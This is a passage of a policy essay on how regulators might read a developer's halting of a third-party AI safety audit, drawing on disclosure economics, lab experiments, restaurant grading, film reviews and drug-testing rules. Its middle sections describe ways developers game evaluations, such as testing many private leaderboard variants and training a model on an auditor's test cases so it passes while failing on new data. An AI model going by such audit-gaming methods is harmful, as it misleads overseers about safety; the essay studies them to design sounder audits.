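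METR's right to announce the redactions mattered because, without it, readers would have blamed METR for the report's thin evidence. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, since METR can't do a second assessment unless the company gives it access again.

### Twenty-seven private variants

A developer that sees its scores first can also choose which of them the public sees. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

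"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test many unreleased models in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Trask and colleagues cite this case in support of double-blind testing, but secret prompts wouldn't have stopped Meta from trying many variants and publishing only the top score. An evaluator that received all the results could have reported how many variants Meta tested.

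Singh and colleagues estimated how much a company gains by testing several variants and keeping the best. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the company's expected score by roughly 100 points, though much of that gain came from real differences in quality between the variants. They also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which finished 17 points apart by chance alone.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, made a similar point in its reply, calling the simulation flawed because picking the best of several different models is partly good product development. It also said that it had made its policy on private tests public, that any provider could request such tests, and that a company couldn't publish its highest test score, since the leaderboard shows a score only for the model the company releases.

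This is a good answer to the charge that companies were collecting lucky scores, because a released model keeps attracting new votes, which reduce the effect of early luck. It works less well for Llama 4. The version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which customers couldn't get. The version that Meta offered for download later ranked far lower.

Neither side's figures show how many bad results developers have withheld elsewhere. Someone who finds no score for a model usually can't tell whether nobody tested it or its developer withdrew the result. Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard ban the withdrawal of scores and limit the number of private variants per company. An auditor could similarly register each test publicly before it starts, so that a missing result would at least be visible.

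## Models of what a refusal to finish implies

A public register can show that an audit began but never produced a verdict. The regulator then has to decide what to do about the model, usually without knowing why the audit stopped. It can ignore the halt, withhold certification, record that the model failed, or punish the halt as a separate offence.

### Four responses to a halt

| Response | What the regulator concludes about the model | What happens to the developer |
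|---|---|---|
| Ignore the halt | Nothing | It carries on as if no audit had begun |
| Withhold the certificate | Nothing | It can't do anything that requires a certificate |
| Record a failure | That the model is unsafe, or counts as unsafe | It faces every consequence of a measured "fail" |
| Punish the halt | Nothing | It pays a penalty, even if the model later turns out to be safe |

The effect of ignoring a halt depends on what the developer may do without an audit. If it may sell the model until the model fails an audit, ignoring the halt has practically the same effect as a pass. If it needs a certificate to sell, ignoring the halt has much the same effect as withholding the certificate.

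A regulator can withhold a certificate without drawing any conclusion from the halt. Suppose it thinks approving an unsafe model does ten times as much harm as turning away a safe one. It should then approve only models with less than a 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe, or about 9%. If 20% of untested models are unsafe, it should turn them all away, whether the audit stopped halfway or never began.

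Recording a refusal to finish as a failure is a claim about the model, so it needs evidence or another justification, such as deterrence. The result matters more if the model is already on sale, because a "fail" could force the developer to withdraw it.

### How strongly a halt points to an unsafe model

Suppose that 20% of audited models are unsafe, and that developers halt 30% of the audits of unsafe models and 3% of the audits of safe ones. In 1,000 audits there are 200 unsafe models, and developers halt 60 of those audits. They also halt 24 of the 800 audits of safe models. So 60 of the 84 halted audits involve an unsafe model, and a halt raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 71%:

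0.20 × 0.30 / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.03) = 0.71.

If developers halt 15% of the audits of safe models, perhaps because they fear for their weights, the number of safe models with halted audits rises from 24 to 120. The chance that a model is unsafe, given that its audit was halted, is then 60 in 180, or about 33%. If developers halt audits of safe and unsafe models equally often, that chance stays at 20%.

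The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the ratio of the two halting rates, which is 10 in the first case, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The chance that a halted model is unsafe also depends on the share of all models that are unsafe. If that share is only 2%, a ratio of 10 raises the chance to just 17%.

Nobody can estimate these rates for AI audits yet, because developers and auditors have completed only a handful of double-blind tests. A regulator that recorded a failure on statistical grounds would be relying on a guess about how developers behave.

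### What the developer knew when it stopped

A developer that knows nothing about the result can't halt because of it. Suppose that technical faults stop 3% of audits, and a developer that expects a "fail" is 27 percentage points more likely to stop. The table shows how the developer's knowledge changes what a halt implies about the model, again assuming that 20% of models are unsafe.

| What the developer knows | Unsafe models halted | Safe models halted | Chance that a halted model is unsafe |
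|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the result | 3% | 3% | 20% |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | 24.6% | 8.4% | 42% |
| The verdict | 30% | 3% | 71% |

Protocols that hide the verdict from the developer therefore make deliberate halts rarer, but they also make each remaining halt weaker evidence against the model. A regulator that requires such a protocol has less reason to treat a halt as an admission that the model would have failed than a regulator whose auditors test models through the developer's own interface.

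The regulator can use the timing of the halt to work out which row applies. In an ordinary test that allows 20 unsafe replies, both the auditor and the developer have the replies. If the developer cuts off access just after the 21st unsafe reply, the auditor can see that the halt came just as the model failed. If the developer withdraws while both sides are still reviewing code, it can only be reacting to its own tests or to something in the auditor's code.

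### Restarts and fresh prompts

If a regulator ignores halts, a developer can keep trying until the model passes. A model with a 10% chance of passing each independent run has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five runs.

Restarts also make a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 800 models are safe and 200 are unsafe, and that safe models pass a run 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. With one run each, 720 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 2.7% of the models that pass are unsafe. If every developer may try up to five times, nearly all the safe models and about 82 of the unsafe ones pass, and the unsafe share rises to 9.3%.

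An auditor that knows the number of attempts can correct for them. To keep the chance of an undeserved pass at 10% over five runs, it would have to make each run hard enough that the unsafe model passes only 2.1% of the time. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a case where the number is unknown because someone runs experiments in private and can prove each result, but not that there were no others. An auditor can count the runs of its own audit because it takes part in them, but it can't count the runs that the developer has abandoned with four other auditors unless they all use the same register.

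Repeating exactly the same test removes chance, but it is safe only if the developer learned nothing about the prompts from the halted run. An auditor can rarely be sure of that when it doesn't know why the run stopped. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows what a developer can do with prompts it has seen.

One of their examples is an insurer that wants to reject as many claims as possible and still pass an audit of its model's accuracy. The insurer adds the auditor's test cases to its training data with the correct answers, along with slightly altered copies of each case, all labelled "reject". It then trains a decision tree on this data. The tree gets the test cases right and rejects almost everything else. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. A proof that the insurer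 trained its model correctly doesn't help, because it did train the model correctly on the data it had manipulated.

Luck and colleagues tested mainly decision trees and have only preliminary results for neural networks, but they found six of nine published audit schemes at least partly open to the attack, mostly because the schemes let the developer see the test data before it commits to a model. In their remedy, the developer first commits to its model, the auditor then draws a fresh sample, and the developer then proves how the model performs on it.

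With *n* fresh test cases and a margin of δ, the chance that the result misleads the auditor is at most

2e^(−2*n*δ²).

For 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives less than one in 1,000. For 1,000 cases it gives 90%, which is useless. But the formula is far too pessimistic for rare errors, because it has to cover every possible error rate. In the audit with 1,000 prompts and a limit of 20 unsafe replies, a model that gives unsafe replies 4% of the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing.

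*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the same problem by recommending that companies agree by contract not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests, and that auditors add marked "canary" data, which can later reveal whether a company has trained on them. These measures discourage reuse but don't make used prompts secret again, so a rerun after an unexplained halt still needs new ones. New prompts reintroduce luck, so the auditor has to keep counting the attempts.

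### The unraveling argument

These calculations take the halting rates as given. Economists instead ask how often a developer would halt if it knew that others would draw conclusions from the halt. In the simplest economic models, only the developer with the worst AI model would have nothing to lose by halting.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, which can hold up to 100, and may not lie but may say as little as they like. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box concludes that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six. Sellers foresee this and state the true number.

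The same reasoning works for a safety score. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers judge a model without a published score by the average they expect of such models. If no developer published, customers would assume 50, so every developer scoring above 50 would publish. Customers would then expect 25 from the rest, and everyone above 25 would publish. The next cut-off is 12.5, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until customers assume that any unpublished score is 0.

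Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a short proof of a general version. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will settle for a report that leaves the buyer with too low an estimate. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high, and the buyer always learns the truth. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

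With a pass/fail verdict, the argument takes only one step. Every developer that passes discloses the result, so a halt means a fail. If the developer can only forecast the verdict, a halt means that it expected to fail.

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that sellers can't lie. A cryptographic audit comes close to meeting this assumption, because a developer can suppress a verdict but can't forge one. Milgrom also requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding, and audits meet these two conditions less easily.

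### Where the argument breaks down

If finishing an audit has large drawbacks for developers, some with decent models will stop. Suppose finishing delays a launch or puts trade secrets at risk, which is as bad for the developer as losing 15 points. A developer whose model scores 30 then gets the equivalent of 15 by finishing. If all developers below 30 stay silent, customers expect an average of 15 from them, so the developer with 30 gains nothing by finishing. Unraveling stops there, and customers can infer only that a silent developer's score is somewhere below 30, not that it is 0.

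Legal liability can be a cost of this kind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. The other nine may have tested without reporting the results, or not tested. Most companies publish capability scores, which help sell models, but publishing a risk could help someone who sues.

Costs don't always stop unraveling, however. The standard result assumes that readers receive a report exactly as the company sent it. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that every company may disclose despite a small cost if readers take in reports imprecisely. A company near the cut-off gains from the imprecision because readers partly confuse it with better companies. At higher costs the model usually has two outcomes, and in the one with more disclosure,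 raising the cost increases disclosure. A regulator therefore can't be sure that making audits cheaper will reduce halts.

Unraveling can also fail when readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that wouldn't help a competitor. In the model that economists took from that paper, a manager may have no information and can't prove it, so one with bad news can pretend to have none. Similarly, a developer that halts an audit to hide a bad result can pretend that it crashed.

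Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the formula for what a rational reader believes after silence in such a model. It is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each one is. For a halted audit, let *q* be the chance of a genuine crash, and let developers halt whenever their score is below *s*. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the reader's estimate is

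[*q* × 50 + (1 − *q*) × (*s*/100) × (*s*/2)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × (*s*/100)].

The 50 is the average score of a model whose audit crashed, and *s*/2 is the average of those whose developers stopped on purpose. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, so the estimate has to equal *s*. Solving this gives

*s* = 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

If 1% of audits crash, developers with scores below about 9 halt, and 10% of all audits end without a result. Only a tenth of those are genuine crashes. If 4% crash, the cut-off rises to about 17, and 20% of all audits end without a result. Because developers can disguise deliberate halts as crashes, a few genuine crashes lead to many more deliberate halts. More reliable software would reduce both.

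Hidden restarts create a similar uncertainty, because outsiders don't know how many results exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) cites a model by Shin in which the evidence is a set of good and bad signals and its owner may reveal any of them. A developer that has finished several private tests can likewise show only the passes. In such models, unraveling fails when a party can't prove that it has revealed all its evidence.

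Finally, some customers may not draw the inference at all. Suppose a quarter of customers assume an average score of 50 when they see none, and the rest reason as Grossman's buyers do. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent. The sophisticated customers expect a silent developer to score 10 and the others expect 50, so the average expectation across all customers is 20. A developer scoring just below 20 therefore gains by staying silent.

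Economists have tested this reasoning in the laboratory and in markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unraveling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can advertise their best benchmark scores and say little about risks. Milgrom considered a mild form of this problem, in which a buyer can take in only some of the facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. But a buyer who sees three good scores can reason this way only if they know the developer ran more than three tests.

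### Objections to recording a failure

The most obvious reason not to treat a halt as a failed audit is that audits can crash. In the first example, with halting rates of 30% and 3%, a regulator that failed every halted model would fail 24 safe ones. A supervised rerun would clear nearly all of them. If developers that stopped on purpose do so again and the rest halt at the same rates as before, about 56 unsafe models and fewer than one safe one would halt twice. A second halt would therefore raise the chance that a model is unsafe to about 99%.

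That calculation assumes the two faults are independent. Incompatible software would stop both runs, however safe the model. Someone from the regulator or a neutral laboratory should therefore supervise the second attempt. A developer can fake a power cut, so the log that both sides keep is weak evidence on its own. But the supervisor can use the cause recorded there to decide what to fix or bypass before the rerun. A deadline of, say, two weeks keeps the developer from delaying until the result no longer matters.

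A developer may also halt because it thinks the auditor is trying to steal the model. This fear is reasonable, and it is strongest for the most valuable models, which may be safe or unsafe. If it leads to many more halts of safe models, a halt is much weaker evidence, as the drop from 71% to 33% showed. But most of the necessary protection can be in place before the audit begins. For outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests company-managed devices, activity logs, supervision, limits on what evaluators may take away, and agreed terms for revoking access.

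With such terms in place, a developer that suspects theft can stop the run, report what it saw and ask for a rerun under tighter security. The regulator shouldn't punish that halt, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. If the developer rejects every arrangement that the regulator and an independent security expert consider safe, fear of theft becomes a less convincing explanation for refusing.

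Legal limits need a different response, because a rerun may be just as unlawful as the first attempt. A court might order the developer to preserve or withhold certain data, or a privacy law might forbid sharing it. Charnock and colleagues point out that documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them, which gives the company a reason to withhold them. They recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle legal demands.

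A developer usually knows about such limits before it sees any prompts and can declare them then. If a legal order arrives during the audit, the regulator can read it and pause the deadline. It shouldn't record a failure, because the order has nothing to do with the model's safety. It can still withhold the certificate, since the order doesn't make the model any safer.

The auditor could also provoke a halt by sending a faulty message, or by demanding access that the agreement doesn't cover and calling the developer's refusal a halt. The regulator therefore shouldn't record a failure unless the protocol or a signed record shows who stopped. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the audit record include the company's objections and the auditor's replies. If the record doesn't settle the matter, a different auditor can do the rerun, and a developer that halts again can't easily blame either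 auditor.

Given these replies, recording a failure is easiest to defend when the developer missed a deadline without a documented excuse and then refused or halted a supervised rerun. Even then, the register should also state that the developer didn't finish the audit, because a customer may want to know that nobody measured the model.

### Announcing the rule in advance

Developers will adapt to whatever rule the regulator announces, so halting rates from before the announcement don't apply afterwards. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) studies a similar problem in American universities, many of which let applicants decide whether to submit a test score. In the paper's model, a university announces the score it will assume for anyone who submits none, and students submit only if theirs is higher.

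Some universities promise not to penalise applicants for a missing test score. Dessein and colleagues interpret one version of this promise to mean that the university assumes the score that the rest of the application would suggest. Students who scored lower than that then withhold their scores. If the university instead assumes a low enough score, everybody submits. Ignoring a halted audit is like promising not to penalise a missing score, and recording it as a failure is like assuming the lowest score.

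Kartik and colleagues analyse a penalty on silence, which corresponds to punishing the halt as a separate offence. The table applies this penalty, in the same units as the safety score, to audits in which 1% of runs crash. Every developer without a result receives the penalty, including those whose audits really crashed.

| Penalty for having no result | Scores that developers hide | Audits without a result | Share of those that are real crashes | Reader's estimate after a halt |
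|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 9 | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 points | Below 5 | 6% | 16% | 10 |
| 15 points | Below 2 | 3% | 33% | 17 |
| 50 points | None | 1% | 100% | 50 |

As the penalty rises, fewer developers halt on purpose, and a halt becomes weaker evidence against the model. At 50 points in the table, every remaining halt is an accident, so a halt gives readers no information about the model. The penalty is still necessary, because deliberate halts would return without it. The regulator should therefore defend a strict rule as a deterrent, not by claiming that halted models are usually unsafe. The supervised rerun also matters more under a strict rule, because a larger share of the penalized developers halted by accident.

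Recording a halt as a failure may not be enough to deter a developer from halting, because a measured failure can be worse for the developer than one recorded by default. If a measured "fail" would cost the developer $150 million, including lawsuits over what the test found, and a "fail" recorded after a halt would cost $100 million, then, as with deposits, the separate penalty for halting has to be more than $50 million.

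Kartik and colleagues show that when another source, such as a second auditor or a whistleblower, may also reveal something about a developer's model, the developer discloses more if silence is penalised and less if disclosure is costly. In the first case, the developer expects the other evidence to move readers towards the truth, so it gains less by halting. In the second, a developer near the cut-off for disclosing has a better model than readers infer from its silence, so it can leave the other source to correct them and avoid the cost of disclosure.

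A strict rule may also lead developers to refuse before an audit starts. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who decide for themselves whether to commission a review may do so mainly when they expect good results. A developer that might fail would then never start an audit, and a penalty for halting would not apply to it unless the rule also covered failure to commission one.

For voluntary reviews, Charnock and colleagues mention a milder option, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not the publication of the review's purpose and dates. Customers could then see that a review took place and that its findings are missing. This deters a developer from blocking the findings only if enough customers infer that they were bad.

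Any of these rules works only if developers believe that the regulator will apply it. In the model of Dessein and colleagues, the university commits to how it will treat missing scores before students decide. A regulator that has made no such commitment will be tempted to be lenient. Once its rule has deterred most deliberate halts, nearly every case it sees involves an honest developer with a broken machine, so leniency seems fair each time. Developers with failing models would soon notice the leniency and start halting audits deliberately. The regulator should therefore announce the acceptable excuses, the evidence they require and the deadline for a rerun when it announces the penalty, so that it can excuse an honest developer without making an exception.

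## Experiments and market data on how silence is read

A regulator would have less need to punish halted audits if customers already treated a missing result as a bad one. Economists have looked for this reaction in students in laboratories and in diners, shoppers and filmgoers. People are often suspicious of silence, but many aren't suspicious enough, so hiding a bad result can still be worthwhile.

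### A guessing game about a hidden number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a game to test how people read silence. A sender knows a secret number and can either show it to a receiver or send nothing, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is, and senders earn more the higher the receiver guesses, so a sender with a low number would rather hide it.

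In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The unraveling argument implies that withholding gains a sender nothing, but these senders had good reason to withhold, because many receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. Senders who expected generous guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

Senders can gain by hiding low numbers even when receivers misjudge silence only slightly. Suppose the number runs from 1 to 5 and senders hide every 1 and 2, so the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who ignores the silence guesses 3. A receiver who guesses 2 has understood that silence is bad news, but a sender with a 1 still gains a full point by hiding it.

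Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust in receivers who had no repeated feedback. A receiver who learns the hidden number after every guess can work out from experience what silence usually means. Benndorf, in *Privacy and Economics*, describes an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which players bid for goods whose quality the seller could reveal. Over several rounds, the players learned to reach the outcome in which sellers reveal everything. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback. If nobody tests a model after its audit stops, they never find out what the company left undisclosed.

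### Workers who hid good news

Silence can also mislead in the other direction, because some people withhold results that would have helped them. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, studied this in a game where disclosure costs money and may feel intrusive. According to Benndorf's thesis, 204 participants in Berlin played workers in groups of six for 15 rounds. Each worker could reveal their productivity at a cost of 100. Workers who stayed silent earned the average productivity of all the silent workers in their group.

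In one of the three markets, the six productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If everybody stays silent, each worker earns the average, 483. Revealing costs 100, so the best worker earns more by revealing (507). That lowers the average for the other five, so the next best worker reveals too, and so on until only the worker with 200 is silent.

Some groups played a neutral version, in which the instructions called the worker's productivity a "number". For the others, the instructions called it the worker's health status, and workers revealed it by buying a health certificate. The payoffs were the same in both versions, and nobody's real health was involved.

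| Productivity | Prediction | Revealed it, neutral version | Revealed it, health version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Silent | 0% | 10% |
| 448 | Reveals | 35% | 32% |
| 510 | Reveals | 71% | 44% |
| 551 | Reveals | 78% | 65% |
| 582 | Reveals | 91% | 81% |
| 607 | Reveals | 96% | 85% |

Across all three markets, workers who should have revealed their productivity stayed silent in 20.8% of decisions in the neutral version and 34.2% in the health version. In both versions, workers rarely revealed their productivity when they should have stayed silent.

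The worker with 448 has the hardest decision, because revealing pays only if all four better workers reveal first. Benndorf counts five steps of reasoning behind the decision to reveal. But silence may have been the right choice for this worker, because enough of the better workers were silent too. At the rates in the neutral column, it would have earned roughly 365, against 348 for revealing.

These rates also imply that the average silent worker had a productivity of about 366 in the neutral version and 412 in the health version, compared with 483 for all workers. An observer should therefore have read silence as a sign of below-average productivity, but one who assumed the worst would have guessed 200, which was much too low. Silence was weaker evidence when the subject sounded private, much as a halt is weaker evidence when developers fear for their trade secrets.

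A formula set the wages in this experiment, so nobody had to interpret the silence. In a follow-up, Benndorf added participants who played employers and bid for the workers, and cut the cost of revealing to almost nothing. Far more workers revealed their productivity, as theory predicts, but the number was still lower than predicted. Workers with low productivity concealed it more often than before, because employers bid less competitively for workers who revealed theirs.

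### Restaurants without a grade in the window

In January 1998, health inspectors in Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant they visited a card with its hygiene grade. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let the owner decide. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants to see how the cards affected their revenue.

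Where restaurants had to display the grade card, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Where display was optional, revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and the results for those with a B or a C weren't significantly different from that. Diners don't seem to have punished restaurants with poor grades when display was optional.

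News reports had stressed that restaurants must show their grades, without explaining that many cities left the choice to the owner. Jin and Leslie suggest that a diner who saw no card could therefore assume the inspector hadn't come yet. A technical fault gives a developer the same kind of innocent explanation, because people can just as easily read "audit not completed" as "audit not finished yet".

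The evidence is suggestive at best. In the optional cities, the estimates for a B and a C were lower than for an A, but the differences could be due to chance. Restaurants there may also have started cleaning up early because they expected the cards to become compulsory. Their inspection scores rose by 3.25 points, not far short of the 4.40 points in cities with compulsory cards. Jin and Leslie warn against treating their comparison of scores as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

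The study is better known for finding that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They traced the apparent effect to a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California, where cases had surged before the grades arrived and then fell. Using the original method, they found nearly the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that never changed their grading. They didn't re-examine the revenue figures, and they say they have no evidence against them.

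### Unlabelled salad dressing

Before American law required nutrition labels on most foods, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to print one. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket sales before and after the change. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't, so unraveling had begun, but it was incomplete because the unlabeled dressings still varied a lot in fat content. Once they had to carry labels, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

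The fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive about the missing labels. A shopper who correctly assumed that an unlabelled dressing had the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still have underestimated the fattest ones, and would have bought less of them after seeing the label. The worst products in a group therefore benefit from silence even when customers judge the group correctly. A list of halted audits would benefit the worst models in the same way, because in an audit that allows 20 unsafe replies, a model on course for 21 would look the same as one on course for 500.

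### Films that critics didn't see

Film studios normally show a film to critics before release, but sometimes withhold it from them. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that the withheld ones earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had seen before release.

The withheld films were mostly poor. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) counted 163 of them among 1,414 releases from 2000 to 2009 in a companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*. When critics did review these films, they rated them on average about 32 points lower than the other films on a 100-point scale. Audiences also rated them lower than the critics' scores would suggest, as one would expect if they had hoped for something better.

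An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, with 856 films, found that films withheld from critics earned a 15% premium in American cinemas but none abroad or in DVD sales, probably because reviews were available by the time those customers chose. If so, studios gained only while reviews were missing, but many people buy tickets on the opening weekend. A developer could similarly gain by halting an audit just before a launch, even if a rerun revealed the model's flaws a month later.

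Brown and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that withholding a film causes the extra revenue. Studios may choose to withhold the films whose audiences care least about reviews. Suspense and horror films, for example, are heavily overrepresented among withheld films. The comparison controls for genre, budget, advertising and critics' ratings, but it can't control for everything a studio knows about its audience.

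Studios withheld about 6% of films in 2000–2005 and 18% in 2006–2009, an increase we would expect if withholding is profitable. The premium was also larger in the later years. In the earlier years it was too small to distinguish from chance, though that period had only 43 withheld films. Brown and colleagues think studios may have been learning how little filmgoers read into missing reviews. Studios release films often and see the takings, so they get repeated feedback that filmgoers mostly lack. AI developers could learn the same lesson if the first few halted audits did them no harm.

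### What to print after "not completed"

Customers sometimes treat silence as a bad sign. Benndorf cites work by Lewis, which found that used cars in online auctions sold for less if the seller left out photographs or details about rust and scratches. A car is a large purchase, and there are few innocent reasons for not photographing the bodywork. Benndorf also cites a study by Jin and Kato, which found that buyers paid substantially more for baseball cards whose sellers claimed high quality, although the cards were no better than others. A developer could exploit the same trust in sellers' claims by halting an audit and then publishing its own reassuring tests.

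In both the experiments and the market data, good results tend to be disclosed, and weak ones stay hidden more often than the simple theory predicts. Both also indicate that some people judge silence too favorably, though the market evidence for this is less certain. None of the studies tested how people read a notice about an AI audit. But if customers react as diners and filmgoers seem to have done, a notice saying only "not completed" would do little damage to a developer with a failing model, because it suggests several causes, most of them harmless.

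A VoxEU column that cites the guessing game concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For audits, the register could state who stopped the run, at what point, and whether the developer could see the replies. Readers would be much less likely to mistake a deliberate stop for a power cut if the entry said "The developer withdrew access after 700 of 1,000 prompts, having seen all the replies".

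The register could also supply the feedback that customers lack. Suppose 20 developers halt an audit and 13 of their models fail a supervised rerun. If the register printed "13 of 20 such models later failed" beside each new halt, readers wouldn't need to work out the developers' motives. Readers who assume that every halted model is dangerous would also see that 7 of the 20 passed. The figure would be unreliable with only a few cases, and it would need updating as developers adapted to the rules.

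### Readers who know better

A regulator has more at stake than participants in the Berlin experiment, who earned an average of €10.70 for about an hour, or a filmgoer, who risks a wasted evening. It can also get more information by reading the log, questioning both sides and ordering a rerun. An experienced auditor may also draw the inference that customers miss. The mistakes of students and consumers are therefore better evidence of how customers would react to a public register than of how a regulator would decide.

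Experts also need feedback, and nobody has yet seen enough halted AI audits to learn from them. They may also be reluctant to act on what they know. After Los Angeles introduced its grades, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think the most plausible explanation is that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Those inspectors had seen the kitchen themselves and knew a B would hurt the owner's business. Similarly, a regulator that understands a halt may still hesitate to record a failure that would take a product off the market.

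## How law, sport, finance and arms inspection treat refusal

Sports testers, transport employers, judges, customs investigators and accountants have dealt with refusals for decades, and all follow written rules for people who won't take a test or hand over evidence. None ignores a refusal, but they differ on whether to punish it, count it as a failure or only withhold approval.

### Drug tests

Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), an athlete who refuses, without "compelling justification", to give a sample commits a violation and normally gets a four-year ban. The testers don't have to show that the athlete took anything. The new code replaces the 2021 version on January 1, 2027, according to Australia's anti-doping agency, Sport Integrity Australia. The 2021 version has the same rule and ban.

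An athlete who is tempted to refuse will compare that ban with the one for a positive test.

| What happened | Usual ban |
|---|---|
| The athlete refused or evaded the test | 4 years, or 2 to 4 in exceptional circumstances |
| The athlete failed to give a sample but shows that this wasn't intentional | 2 years |
| Positive test for a substance such as an anabolic steroid | 4 years, or 2 if the athlete shows how it got into their body and that this wasn't intentional |
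| Positive test for a "specified" substance, which people often take for other reasons | 2 years, or 4 if the agency proves intent |
| Positive test for a recreational drug taken outside competition, for reasons unrelated to sport | 2 months |

So an athlete rarely gains by refusing, and loses a great deal if the test would have found only a recreational drug. But an athlete who avoids the test may keep the agency from discovering aggravating circumstances, which can extend a ban by up to two years.

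The code doesn't define "compelling justification", so hearing panels decide what counts. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang questioned the credentials of testers who had come to his home, and a security guard smashed the container of his blood sample with a hammer. The Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years. A Swiss court annulled that ruling over an arbitrator's apparent bias, and a new panel imposed a ban of four years and three months. In the first ruling, the arbitrators noted that Sun could have left the samples intact with the testers while he disputed their credentials. A developer that doubts an auditor's authority could similarly let the run finish and have a third party keep the result sealed until the dispute is settled.

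The code is more lenient about missed appointments. Top athletes have to report where testers can find them, and they commit a violation only if they accumulate three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months. A regulator could apply a similar rule to halts that look like crashes. If independent accidents stop 3% of audits and a developer goes through five audits in a year, the chance that accidents stop three or more is about 1 in 3,900.

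American transport rules treat refusing a drug or alcohol test much like failing one. FMCSA's *What if I fail or refuse a test?*, a guide from the federal agency for truck and bus safety, describes refusing as "generally equivalent" to testing positive. In both cases the driver must stop driving commercial vehicles until they complete a return-to-duty process with a substance abuse specialist.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.191* lists the acts that count as refusing a drug test, which leaves little to argue about. They include leaving before the test is over, refusing to empty one's pockets, wearing a device that could interfere with the test and tampering with the sample. The collector records what happened, but the employer decides whether it was a refusal. A job applicant who leaves before the test begins hasn't refused, though they can't start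 safety-critical work without a negative result. Similarly, if a developer withdraws an unreleased model before its audit starts, a regulator could withhold the certificate without recording a failure.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.193* covers employees who can't produce enough urine for a drug test. The collector offers the employee up to 40 ounces of fluid and waits up to three hours for another attempt. If that fails, the employee has five days to see a doctor with relevant expertise. If the doctor finds that a medical condition probably explains the problem, the physician reviewing the test can cancel it. Otherwise the failure is recorded as a refusal. Unsupported claims of "situational anxiety" don't count as a medical condition. The doctor's report must include only the medical details needed to explain the conclusion.

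An AI regulator could copy most of this procedure. A supervised rerun could replace the second attempt, and a neutral engineer could replace the doctor, confirming that a developer's security concern is real without publishing details of its systems.

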